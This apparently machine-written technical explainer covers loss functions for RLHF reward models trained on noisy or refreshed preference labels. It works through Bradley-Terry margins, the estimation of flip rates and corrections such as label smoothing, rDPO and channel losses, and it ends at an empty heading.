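# Loss functions for reward models trained on noisy or repeatedly refreshed preference labels

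## What a reward model learns from and how its loss works

A reward model is a neural network that gives an output a score, usually a single number, which should be higher for better outputs. Developers of language models train one because nobody can write a formula for qualities such as helpfulness, but people can pick the better of two answers. The developers collect many such choices, fit the reward model to them, and then adjust the language model (called the *policy*) so that its responses score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a fixed environment, such as a game, returns the reward. In RLHF, a reward model learned from data takes the environment's place (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

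The score therefore stands in for quality, and it can be no better than the judgements behind it. Those judgements are often wrong. Some may come from the model's own earlier predictions, and developers may replace judgements or add new ones during training. What the network learns from such data depends on the loss function, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the labels. Training lowers this number step by step.

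### From two responses to a gradient

Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a news article. A language model writes two summaries, A and B, and an annotator prefers A. The dataset gains one record containing the prompt, the two responses and the label 1 (it would be 0 if the annotator had preferred B). Labels can come from members of the public, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also lists expert raters, AI feedback and automatic task verifiers as sources. It warns that the choice of pairs limits what a reward model can learn. If every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn to reward crude habits of refusal or formatting and learn nothing subtle about truthfulness. Developers favour pairs over marks out of ten largely because people find it much easier to state a preference than to give a calibrated score. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison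 Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) makes the same point.

The reward model is usually a language model with one small linear layer on top, which turns the network's internal representation of the prompt and response into a number. It scores each response separately. The *margin* is one response's score minus the other's. If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4, A's margin over B is 0.8.

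Getting from a margin to a probability takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each item has a positive strength $s$, and a judge prefers A to B with probability $s_A/(s_A+s_B)$, so an item with twice the strength of its rival wins two comparisons in three. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

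$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(m), \qquad m = r_A - r_B,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A margin of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, and the margin of 0.8 to 0.69. The exact curve rests on an assumption about noise: *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry by treating the difference between two responses' scores as random, with a logistic distribution of unit scale.

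The loss follows by maximum likelihood. The model assigns probability $\sigma(m)$ to the label $y=1$ and $1-\sigma(m)$ to the label $y=0$. Taking the negative logarithm of whichever applies gives the *pairwise logistic loss*,

$$L(m,y) = -y\log\sigma(m) - (1-y)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(m)\bigr).$$

Most papers put the preferred response first, so that $y$ is always 1 and only $-\log\sigma(m)$ remains; some write the same quantity as $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Since the derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, the first term contributes $-y(1-\sigma(m))$ to the gradient and the second contributes $(1-y)\sigma(m)$. They add up to

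$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = \sigma(m) - y,$$

the predicted probability minus the label. In the example this is 0.69 − 1 = −0.31. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the step raises the margin, with equal upward pressure on A's score and downward pressure on B's. Had the annotator clicked on B by mistake, the gradient would have been +0.69, more than twice as strong and in the wrong direction.

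### Seven against three, and one against none

Suppose ten annotators compare the two summaries and seven choose A. Their losses add up to $-7\log\sigma(m) - 3\log(1-\sigma(m))$, whose derivative is $10\,\sigma(m) - 7$. The derivative is zero when $\sigma(m) = 0.7$, at a margin of $\log(7/3)$, or about 0.85. A single record with a *soft label* of 0.7, a probability in place of a 0 or a 1, has derivative $\sigma(m) - 0.7$ and leads to the same margin. The average loss per annotator is 0.61 at this margin and 0.69 at a margin of zero, but it rises to 0.95 at an overconfident margin of 3.

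With one annotator and a *hard label* of 1, the gradient is $\sigma(m) - 1$, which is negative at every finite margin. The loss is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and it keeps falling as the margin grows, so the best-fitting margin is infinite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) notes that a true preference of 0.8 can easily look like certainty when there are only a few labels. With three labels, the chance that all three favour the better response is 0.8³, or 51%, and with one label per pair, every pair looks certain.

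In practice, the score margins that a reward model learns between responses stay finite. The same weights score every response, so the network cannot set each pair's margin independently. Developers also commonly train on the data only once, which Lambert explains as a guard against overfitting. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe the result as an underfitted reward function and consider it useful because it keeps the policy from being optimized toward extreme scores.

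Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected pairwise loss always equals a constant plus the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true preference probability and the predicted one. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they coincide. For the ten annotators who split seven to three, the constant is 0.61, and the extra 0.34 at a margin of 3 is the divergence. With enough data and a flexible enough network, minimizing the loss therefore recovers the true preference probabilities whenever some set of scores can produce them. Drawing the better and the worse response independently for each prompt, for example from a "good" and a "bad" generator, guarantees that such scores exist.

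People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different attribute dominates each comparison, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains. No scalar reward can capture such a cycle, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) observes. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of each preference equal a difference in scores, and the differences around a cycle must add up to zero. If each of the three preferences holds with probability 0.7, however, the log-odds add up to 2.54. When the three pairs are equally common, the loss is lowest when all three responses have the same score, so the model predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair.

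Disagreement among annotators is harder to notice. A preference probability of 0.7 can arise because every annotator is unsure and picks A 70% of the time, or because 70% of annotators firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify such groups and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. The three votes for B in the example may therefore be errors or real preferences, and the pairwise loss treats both the same way.

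### Only differences count

Adding 100 to both scores in the first example gives A 101.2 and B 100.4, but the margin is still 0.8, so the probability, the loss and the gradient don't change. The same is true of adding any amount that depends only on the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this in a lemma. A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another is therefore no evidence about which response is better, and the general level of the scores can drift during training without changing the loss. The paper mentions the usual remedy, which is to normalise scores so that they average zero on each prompt. Scaling the scores does matter, because doubling both original scores raises the margin to 1.6 and the predicted probability from 0.69 to 0.83.

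This cancellation also makes it possible to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, puts the quantity

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

into the pairwise logistic loss in place of the score. Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ is a constant; the one remaining term in the derivation depends only on the prompt and drops out of the margin.

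DPO experiments are therefore direct evidence of how this loss behaves with bad labels, but only indirect evidence about reward models, because DPO computes its score differently. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary reward models with DPO-style scorers trained from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss. In a small controlled test, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of scorer ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward model still had an accuracy of 1, while the DPO-style scorer's accuracy fell to about 0.02, so it ranked nearly every pair backwards. Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to the DPO score's dependence on the particular tokens in a response. The gap was smaller on larger datasets, and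 when the test moved to a new domain, such as from general chat to mathematics, the DPO-style scorer did as well or better. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that an underfitted reward model protects against overfitting, and that DPO loses this protection. A correction for noisy labels that reduces overfitting in DPO may therefore help a reward model less.

### Two losses with the same target

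The pairwise logistic loss is a form of cross-entropy, which is one of several losses that recover a true probability. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule *proper* if forecasting the outcome's true distribution gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other forecast does equally well. Cross-entropy and squared error on a probability are both strictly proper. If the true probability is $q$ and the prediction is $p$, the expected squared error is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$. The derivative of the expected cross-entropy is $(p-q)/\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)$. Both derivatives are zero only at $p=q$.

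Even a loss as simple as absolute error is not proper. Its expected value is $q(1-p)+(1-q)p$. For $q=0.7$, this equals $0.7-0.4p$, which is lowest at $p=1$, so a model that minimises it predicts a probability of 1 when the labels split seven to three.

Squared error and cross-entropy are minimised in expectation by the same predicted probability, but their gradients differ. With respect to the margin, the gradient is $p-y$ for cross-entropy and $2(p-y)\,p(1-p)$ for squared error. The extra factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks towards zero as the prediction approaches 0 or 1, so squared error has little effect on the pairs that the model gets most confidently wrong, while cross-entropy has close to its largest effect on them. For a pair with margin −5 and label 1, the gradient is −0.99 for cross-entropy and −0.013 for squared error. The larger gradient is preferable if the model is wrong about the pair,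 and the smaller one if the label is wrong.

### Two questions inside "regression or classification"

Training a reward model involves two separate choices that people often conflate when they ask whether to use regression or classification. The first is whether annotators rate single responses or compare pairs. The second is whether to fit the resulting targets by minimising squared error or cross-entropy, and all four combinations exist.

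| Data | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of single responses | Rating regression: a predicted score of 3.4 against a rating of 4 | Predicted probabilities against a right-or-wrong label, or against a rating placed in one of several bins |
| Pairs | A predicted preference probability, or the margin itself, against a numerical target | The pairwise logistic loss |

Outcome reward models, which Lambert describes, belong in the top right corner. They predict the probability that a solution ends in the correct answer, and developers train them with cross-entropy on solutions individually marked right or wrong. A developer could instead turn the same marks into pairs by matching each correct solution with an incorrect one for the same problem, then apply the pairwise logistic loss. IPO, an alternative to DPO from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, belongs in the bottom left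 corner. Its loss is the squared distance between the policy's margin and a finite target, so the best margin is finite even when the preference is unanimous.

Results about which type of label to use do not determine which loss to use, or the reverse. Comparing rating regression with the pairwise logistic loss changes both, so a difference in accuracy could come from either. The two methods are still mathematically related, since *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a small squared error on ratings guarantees an upper limit on the error in pairwise probabilities. The proof assumes that the true preferences are the ones the ratings imply, so this guarantee does not account for errors in the ratings.

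### Where the targets go wrong

A proper loss recovers the probability of the recorded label, which may differ from the probability of the correct label. Suppose the annotator skims the two summaries and picks the smoother one, even though it gets a date wrong. The record then holds a 1 where it should hold a 0. The probability of such a reversal is the *flip rate*. When the flip rate is high, the model can fit the recorded preferences perfectly and still misestimate the strength of the correct ones.

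Developers who distrust their hard labels sometimes blend them with the model's own predictions. For the pair with label 1 and predicted probability 0.69, an equal blend gives a target of 0.845. This is a *bootstrapped target*, one that depends partly on the model's current or earlier output. It reduces the effect of a wrong label, but it can also preserve the model's mistakes. If the prediction fully replaces the label, the gradient starts at 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, so the pair provides no correction at that point.

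Labels may also change during training. If a second annotator notices the wrong date in the same pair of summaries and changes the label from 1 to 0, the best-fitting margin for that pair goes from plus infinity to minus infinity. Such a *refreshed label* makes the target *non-stationary*, meaning that its value changes while the input stays the same. Reinforcement learning has long dealt with this problem in value functions, which are networks that predict future reward. Lambert notes that their targets usually come from the current policy's own attempts and so change as the policy does. Reward models face a related problem when developers add comparisons of a newer policy's responses, often to prevent *overoptimisation*, the point at which further increases in the learned reward lower the quality it was meant to measure. The old pairs may keep their labels, but the mix of responses that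 the model has to score changes.

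## Estimating how noisy the preference labels are

A developer needs to know roughly how many labels are wrong, and which pairs they belong to, before choosing a loss that allows for wrong labels. *RE-PO*, a paper on training language models with unreliable feedback, lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and low-effort answers among the causes, and these don't all leave the same pattern in the data.

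An annotator who occasionally clicks the wrong button produces uniform flips, where every label is equally likely to be wrong. An annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality produces one-sided flips, because the errors occur only where GPT-3 gave the better answer. Flips can also depend on the pair, since two summaries of nearly equal quality are easier to confuse than a good one and a bad one. AI judges may err in a fixed direction. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates such a judge by defining true quality as a weighted sum of 20 features and giving the judge slightly different weights. The judge is deterministic, so it gets the same pairs wrong every time.

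The pairwise loss does not distinguish real disagreement between annotators from error. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement in subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech often reflects a real plurality of meanings. To separate disagreement from error, let $p$ be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer A if they made no mistakes, and let the flip rate $e$ be the probability that the recorded label differs from that error-free choice. If annotators are almost evenly divided, $p$ is near one half even when $e$ is zero.

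### When one-sided noise acts like uniform noise

The order in which a dataset lists two responses is arbitrary. Swapping the responses and reversing the label preserves the preference, and the loss stays the same because the margin changes sign along with the label. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) remarked briefly in *ROPO*, a method for training on noisy preferences, that this symmetry makes one-sided and uniform noise equivalent. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved the equivalence as a lemma with an exact rate in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*.

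Suppose the first-listed response is the better one in a share $\pi$ of the pairs (the *class prior*). Labels that should favour the first response flip at rate $\varepsilon_p$, and labels that should favour the second flip at rate $\varepsilon_n$. Now swap each pair with probability one half. Each response is then equally likely to be the better one, and labels in both directions flip at the same rate,

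$$e = \pi\,\varepsilon_p + (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon_n.$$

In Nishimori and colleagues' example, the class prior is 0.8 and the error rates are 0 and 0.5, so the equivalent flip rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The responses don't actually need to be swapped, because swapping them doesn't affect the loss. The argument only requires that the model's output for a pair change sign when the responses are swapped, as a difference between two scores always does.

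However, the proof shows only that the average flip rates match, not that individual pairs have the same flip rate. In the example of 100 pairs, all ten wrong labels fall among the 20 in which the second response is better, and swapping doesn't spread them over the other 80. If GPT-4 wrote every first response, a reward model could learn to recognise GPT-4's style and reward it. The noise is the same for every pair only when the bias follows something unrelated to content, as when an annotator favours whichever response appears first on the screen and the developer randomises the screen order. With error rates of 0 and 0.5, every pair then has a flip rate of 0.25.

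Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out noise that depends on the pair. They also require both error rates to be below 0.5, which rules out one of their motivating cases, the annotator who always prefers GPT-4, whose error rates are 0 and 1. With a class prior of 0.8, the formula would return a modest 0.2 for this annotator, even though the labels would record only which model wrote each response.

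### What flips do to the fitted margin

A record can favour A in two ways. Either the annotator prefers A and the label stays as it is, with probability $(1-e)p$, or the annotator prefers B and the label flips, with probability $e(1-p)$. The observed probability is the sum,

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

The pairwise logistic loss fits $q$, not $p$. Liang and colleagues prove the same relation for DPO.

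For a pair with $p = 0.9$ and a flip rate of 0.2, the fitted probability is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and the margin falls from log(0.9/0.1), about 2.20, to log(0.74/0.26), about 1.05. Even if every careful annotator preferred A, the observed probability would be only 0.8, so the best-fitting margin for any pair at this flip rate cannot exceed log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. For a flip rate $e$ below one half, the limit is $\log\bigl((1-e)/e\bigr)$.

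Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$. Flips shrink every probability's distance from one half by the same factor, which is 0.6 in this example. The better response is still preferred more often as long as the flip rate is below one half, so uniform noise preserves the order of each pair when data are unlimited. Margins shrink by different factors, from 0.20 to 0.12 at $p = 0.55$ and from 4.60 to 1.35 at $p = 0.99$, so multiplying all the fitted scores by a constant cannot restore them.

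The uneven shrinkage also makes the margins of different pairs inconsistent. Suppose careful annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.9 and B to C with probability 0.9. Under Bradley-Terry the margins add up, so A's true margin over C is 4.39. After 20% flips, the best-fitting margin is 1.05 for each neighbouring pair and 1.34 for A over C. The two neighbouring margins add up to 2.09, so no set of scores matches all three. A network trained on few direct comparisons of A with C could therefore learn a margin above log 4 (about 1.39) for them, since that ceiling applies only to pairs that the network fits to their own labels.

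### Reading a flip rate from repeated labels

The cheapest way to estimate $e$ is to have two annotators label the same pairs independently. If every pair has one right answer, the annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, √(2 × 0.73 − 1) is 0.678 and the flip rate is about 16%. The disagreement rate is higher, at 27%, because the annotators disagree whenever exactly one of them makes an error.

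Real disagreement changes the calculation. Two records of the same pair agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Substituting the flip formula and averaging over pairs gives

$$2a - 1 = (1-2e)^2 \times \text{average of } (2p-1)^2.$$

The last factor is 1 only if careful annotators would all agree on every pair. If they would instead split 84 to 16 on every pair, agreement would be 73% without any errors. If they would split 90 to 10, the same 73% would imply a flip rate of 7.6%. The simple formula attributes all disagreement to error, so its estimate of 16% is too high when some of the disagreement reflects real differences in preference.

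Other departures from the assumptions make the estimate too low. Two annotators may both be misled by the same fluent but false sentence, and their agreement then looks like evidence of accuracy. Flip rates that vary between pairs also lower the estimate. If half the pairs have no flips and the other half have a rate of 32%, the average is 16%, but agreement is 78%, higher than it would be with a uniform 16% rate, so the formula returns 12%.

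The formula also needs exactly two possible labels. With more than two, two annotators can both be wrong and still disagree, so agreement relates to error differently. For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators each chose one of four labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of the samples, compared with the 6.25% expected from random guessing. This comparison rules out pure guessing but does not give an error rate.

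Agreement is informative only if the second label is independent of the first. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured agreement on HelpSteer3, an Nvidia dataset in which annotators mark both the direction and the strength of a preference. Agreement between one withheld vote and the other annotators' votes was 3.65 percentage points higher for strong judgements than for weak ones, so strength helps only a little in identifying which labels to trust. A second comparison reused the votes that had formed the combined label, so it necessarily found 100% agreement at every strength other than a tie.

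A developer who has many labels from each annotator can estimate each person's reliability separately. The classic method, from Dawid and Skene in 1979, infers the true labels and the annotators' error rates together. *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language models. The adapted method starts with a guess at each annotator's reliability, then uses that guess and the model's current prediction to compute the probability that each label is correct. Suppose an annotator is right 80% of the time and the model gives A a probability of 0.9. A vote for A is then correct with probability 0.72/0.74, or 97%, and a vote for B with probability 0.08/0.26, or 31%. The average of these probabilities over an annotator's labels becomes that annotator's new reliability, the model trains on the same probabilities as soft labels, and the cycle repeats.

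Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. This condition is hard to meet because different combinations of preference and noise can produce the same labels. For example, an observed probability of 0.74 is equally consistent with $p = 0.9$ and 20% flips or $p = 0.74$ and no flips. If the model has fitted the noisy labels closely, little disagreement remains to attribute to annotator error.

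### Auditing a sample and swapping the order

Carefully relabeling a small sample can provide an estimate of the flip rate that annotator agreement alone cannot. The developer draws pairs at random from the training data, hides the original labels and asks annotators with more time or expertise to judge the pairs again. If 32 of 200 original labels are judged wrong, the estimated flip rate is 16%. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.16 \times 0.84/200}$, or 2.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 11% to 21%. Halving the width of that interval would take a sample of about 800 pairs.

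Auditors also make mistakes, and held-out test labels have the same problem. If auditors err independently at rate $b$, the observed mismatch is $d = e + b - 2eb$, so the flip rate is $e = (d-b)/(1-2b)$. With a mismatch of 16% and an auditor error rate of 3%, the estimated flip rate falls to 13.8%. Pairs on which several auditors still differ after discussing their reasons are better counted separately, since they may reflect real disagreement.

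An audit can also show where errors are concentrated. A higher flip rate when a particular model wrote the better response suggests one-sided noise, and a higher rate among close pairs suggests noise that depends on the pair. Estimates from small subgroups are rough. With 20 pairs and a flip rate of 16%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points.

A developer can test an AI judge for position bias by running each comparison twice, with the responses in opposite orders. If the judge picks a different response after the swap, its verdict depended on position. Suppose this happens on 20% of the pairs. If the developer had run each comparison only once, in a random order, about half of those verdicts would have been wrong, or 10% of the whole dataset. Order-swapping cannot detect a bias towards content. A judge that always picks the longer response gives the same answer both times. The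 simulated judge in *ABC-Align* would too, and the agreement formula would put its flip rate at zero no matter how many labels it got wrong. An audit by people who don't share the bias would find those errors.

### Where "20 to 40%" comes from

Papers on noisy preferences commonly say that 20 to 40% of labels are wrong. Liang and colleagues attach seven citations to the figure, and Cao and colleagues repeat it. It comes from the abstract of *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), who compiled it from earlier work rather than measuring it. For human annotators, they give a range of 19 to 37%, citing Zheng and colleagues (2023), who studied crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. Their other figures are for AI judges and reward models.

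These rates measure mismatch with a reference, so they equal flip rates only if the reference is always right. Two sources that are each independently wrong 16% of the time disagree on 27% of pairs, which is well inside the quoted range. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise at 5 to 20%, but offers no supporting data.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on five public datasets. The share of labels flagged ranged from 1.44% to 47.77%.

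| Labels | Reported rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers on MT-Bench | 19–37% | Mismatches, compiled by Gao and colleagues |
| AI judges on five datasets | 15% to about 41% | Mismatches, from the same compilation |
| Reward models on four datasets | 21–37% | Mismatches, from the same compilation |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback | 1.4%, 3.6%, 6.1% | Samples flagged in the study by Pan and colleagues |
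| HH-RLHF | 39.0% | Flagged samples, same study |
| SHP | 47.8% | Flagged samples, same study |

Nobody confirmed that the flagged labels were errors. Pan and colleagues also work with labels on single responses, so their rates don't translate directly into flip rates for pairs. For example, if 47.77% of SHP's pairwise labels were flipped uniformly at random, no reward model could agree with more than about 52% of them on average. But Gao and colleagues' compilation lists a reward model with a mismatch rate of only 26.3% on that dataset. A developer would get a better estimate by auditing 200 pairs than by using a rate from this table.

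### What the noise costs

The best-known estimate of the damage, also from Gao and colleagues, is that ten percentage points more noise can lower the win rate by about thirty points. Later papers often quote it without describing the experimental conditions. The experiments, from 2024, used DPO to train T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, on summarisation and dialogue. They used a larger reward model both to define the correct preferences and to measure how often the trained model beat its starting version. Ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points only when more than 40% of the labels were already wrong. Below 30% noise, the same increase lowered it by less than ten points. Even at 45% noise, the trained model won more than half of its comparisons.

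The flip formula may explain why the damage accelerates. Going from no noise to 10% reduces the factor $1-2e$ from 1 to 0.8, a loss of one fifth, while going from 40% to 50% reduces it from 0.2 to 0. The number of labels needed to detect a weak preference grows roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$, so 20% noise requires about 2.8 times as many labels as no noise, and 40% requires 25 times as many.

Gao and colleagues found that uniform flips and two kinds of pair-dependent noise did similar harm when the overall noise rate was the same. But removing pairs that the larger reward model scored nearly equally helped only against pair-dependent noise. It did nothing against uniform flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones.

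Nishimori and colleagues provide more direct evidence on reward models. They trained a small network on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with larger digits counting as better. With the pairwise logistic loss, the network's accuracy on new pairs fell from 89.8% without added flips to 73.9% at a flip rate of 20% and 58.3% at 40%. The flips hurt DPO on a three-billion-parameter language model much less. With 40% of the labels flipped, its win rate fell from 84.5% to 79.6% on one dataset and from 60.3% to 55.5% on another. One possible reason is that the digit network went through its data 100 times and could memorise the flips, while the language model saw each pair once. The language datasets also contained an unknown amount of noise before the added flips.

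In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (September 2026) treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, using the pairwise logistic loss and a single pass. For the noisy runs, they drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probability, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless values. They then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest true reward it reached.

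This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, with or without noise. For the smallest model, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation on noiseless labels and 95.1% on noisy ones. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, it explained 98.9% and 96.3%. Aouad and colleagues suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. Their percentages describe only the shape of the curve, which could stay the same even if noise lowered the reward at every point.

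The 33.6% is also not a flip rate in the sense of $e$. Labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model have the probabilities that the pairwise logistic loss assumes, so $q = p$ and the best-fitting margins remain correct. The randomness makes each label less informative but doesn't compress the scores. If uniform flips of otherwise certain preferences had reversed the same share of labels, no pair's best-fitting margin could have exceeded log(0.664/0.336), or 0.68. A developer who knows only that a third of the labels are reversed cannot distinguish these cases, and a loss corrected for uniform flips would exaggerate the margins if the labels came from the Bradley-Terry model.

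## Correcting the pairwise loss for wrong labels

A developer who has estimated the flip rate can adjust the loss for it. This section compares the possible corrections using the pair from the previous section. Careful annotators would choose response A with probability 0.9, but after 20% of labels are flipped, the recorded label is A with probability 0.74, so the uncorrected loss fits a margin of 1.05 instead of 2.20.

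### Label smoothing shrinks the fit twice

Label smoothing replaces the hard labels 1 and 0 with the soft labels $1-e$ and $e$, here 0.8 and 0.2. Mitchell proposed it for DPO in 2023 as *conservative DPO*, or cDPO. With $L$ for the pairwise logistic loss, the smoothed loss for a recorded label $y$ is

$$(1-e)\,L(m,y) + e\,L(m,1-y).$$

Over many labels, the average target is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. The fitted probability is therefore about 0.64 and the margin 0.59. The flips had already lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.74, and smoothing applies the same shrinkage again.

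Smoothing to a soft label of 0.8 counts the noise twice when the network sees several labels for the same pair, or for similar pairs, because their disagreement already reflects the noise. The value seems reasonable because a record taken alone is right 80% of the time if every pair has one correct answer. Smoothing still helps against overconfidence, since with one hard label per pair the uncorrected loss is lowest at an infinite margin and the smoothed loss is lowest at a margin of log 4, or 1.39. It also keeps the two responses in the right order, because 0.64 is above one half.

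### Two corrections that recover 0.9

In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues showed how to build a loss whose average over the flips equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied the idea to DPO in 2024 as *robust DPO*, or rDPO. For the pairwise loss, this *unbiased correction* is

$$\frac{(1-e)\,L(m,y) - e\,L(m,1-y)}{1-2e}.$$

To check the correction, suppose the correct label is 1. The recorded label is then 1 with probability $1-e$ and 0 with probability $e$. When we average over both cases, the two $L(m,0)$ terms cancel, and the $L(m,1)$ terms have a total weight of $\bigl((1-e)^2 - e^2\bigr)/(1-2e)$, which is 1.

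Because $L$ is linear in the label, the corrected loss is the ordinary loss with $(y-e)/(1-2e)$ in place of $y$. At a flip rate of $e = 0.2$, a label of 1 becomes 1.33 and a label of 0 becomes −0.33. If the true probability is 0.90, 74% of the observed labels are 1. The average target is then 0.74 × 1.33 − 0.26 × 0.33 = 0.90, so the fit recovers the true probability.

No probability can reach a target of 1.33, however. For a single record with label 1, the gradient is $\sigma(m) - 1.33$, which is below −0.33 at every margin. The loss therefore has no lower bound. It is about −3.3 at a margin of 10 and −33 at a margin of 100. A network flexible enough to fit each pair separately can lower its training loss indefinitely by increasing the margins, including those of pairs with wrong labels. Repeated labels for a pair help, but the best margin is finite only if the observed share of votes for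 A is between 20% and 80%. With ten labels on the example pair, there is a 22% chance that nine or ten favour A, which again puts the average target above 1.

The *channel correction* leaves the labels alone and adjusts the prediction. It passes the model's probability through the same flips that the labels went through, and then compares the result with the record. For a label of 1, the loss is

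$$-\log\bigl[(1-e)\,\sigma(m) + e\,(1-\sigma(m))\bigr],$$

and for a label of 0 the two probabilities change places. The expression in brackets is the model's probability for the *recorded* label. The expected loss is lowest when this equals 0.74, which requires $\sigma(m) = (0.74-0.2)/0.6 = 0.9$. The loss on any single record cannot fall below −log 0.8, or 0.22. With one label per pair the best margin is still infinite, but a network gains little by pursuing it: going from a margin of 3 to infinity lowers the loss by only 0.04.

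Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive a loss for separate reward models and a matching one for policies. The reward-model version for a label of 1 is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(m)+a}{\exp(m)+1}, \qquad a = \frac{e}{1-e}.$$

The fraction equals the bracketed term in the channel correction, divided by $1-e$. Despite its name, the Unbiased Reward Model loss is therefore the channel correction plus a constant. Unlike the rDPO-style correction, it has a lower bound.

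Wang, Liu and colleagues also show that the gradient of this loss is largest at a margin of $\tfrac12\log a$, which is −0.69 for a flip rate of 0.2, and shrinks when the model confidently predicts the opposite of the label. They also give a formula for correcting a margin after ordinary training, which turns the example's 1.05 back into 2.20. However, the formula needs both responses, and reinforcement learning scores responses one at a time, so they build the correction into the loss. The formula also has no solution at this flip rate for margins above log 4, which a network trained on a finite dataset can easily produce. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that their two losses outperform earlier robust methods across several datasets.

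### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Both corrections need a value for $e$. If the recorded labels favour A with probability 0.74 and the developer assumes a rate $\hat e$, the fitted probability is $(0.74-\hat e)/(1-2\hat e)$.

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted probability | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 20% (correct) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 0.98 | 3.89 |
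| 30% | none below 1 | infinite |

Underestimating the flip rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, while overestimating it exaggerates the preference. If the estimate is above 26%, no finite margin minimises either loss. The unbiased loss then has no lower bound, even with unlimited labels. The channel loss also keeps falling as the margin grows, but its gradient shrinks. The audit of 200 pairs in the previous section gave an interval of 11% to 21% for the flip rate, and across that range the fitted probability rises from 0.81 to 0.91.

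Wang, Liu and colleagues recommend overestimating the flip rate rather than underestimating it. They prove that their loss still has the right solution when the actual flip rate is lower than the assumed one. But the proof assumes every true preference has probability 1, in which case an infinite margin is correct. If only 10% of labels flip on the example pair, the recorded labels favour A with probability 0.82. A developer who assumes 20% then gets a target of 1.03, which turns a preference of 0.9 into a certainty. Because the true rate is unknown, Wang, Liu and colleagues treat $a$ as a setting to tune. Tuning it on held-out accuracy would not reveal inflated margins, since accuracy depends only on which response scores higher.

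### Losses that need no flip rate

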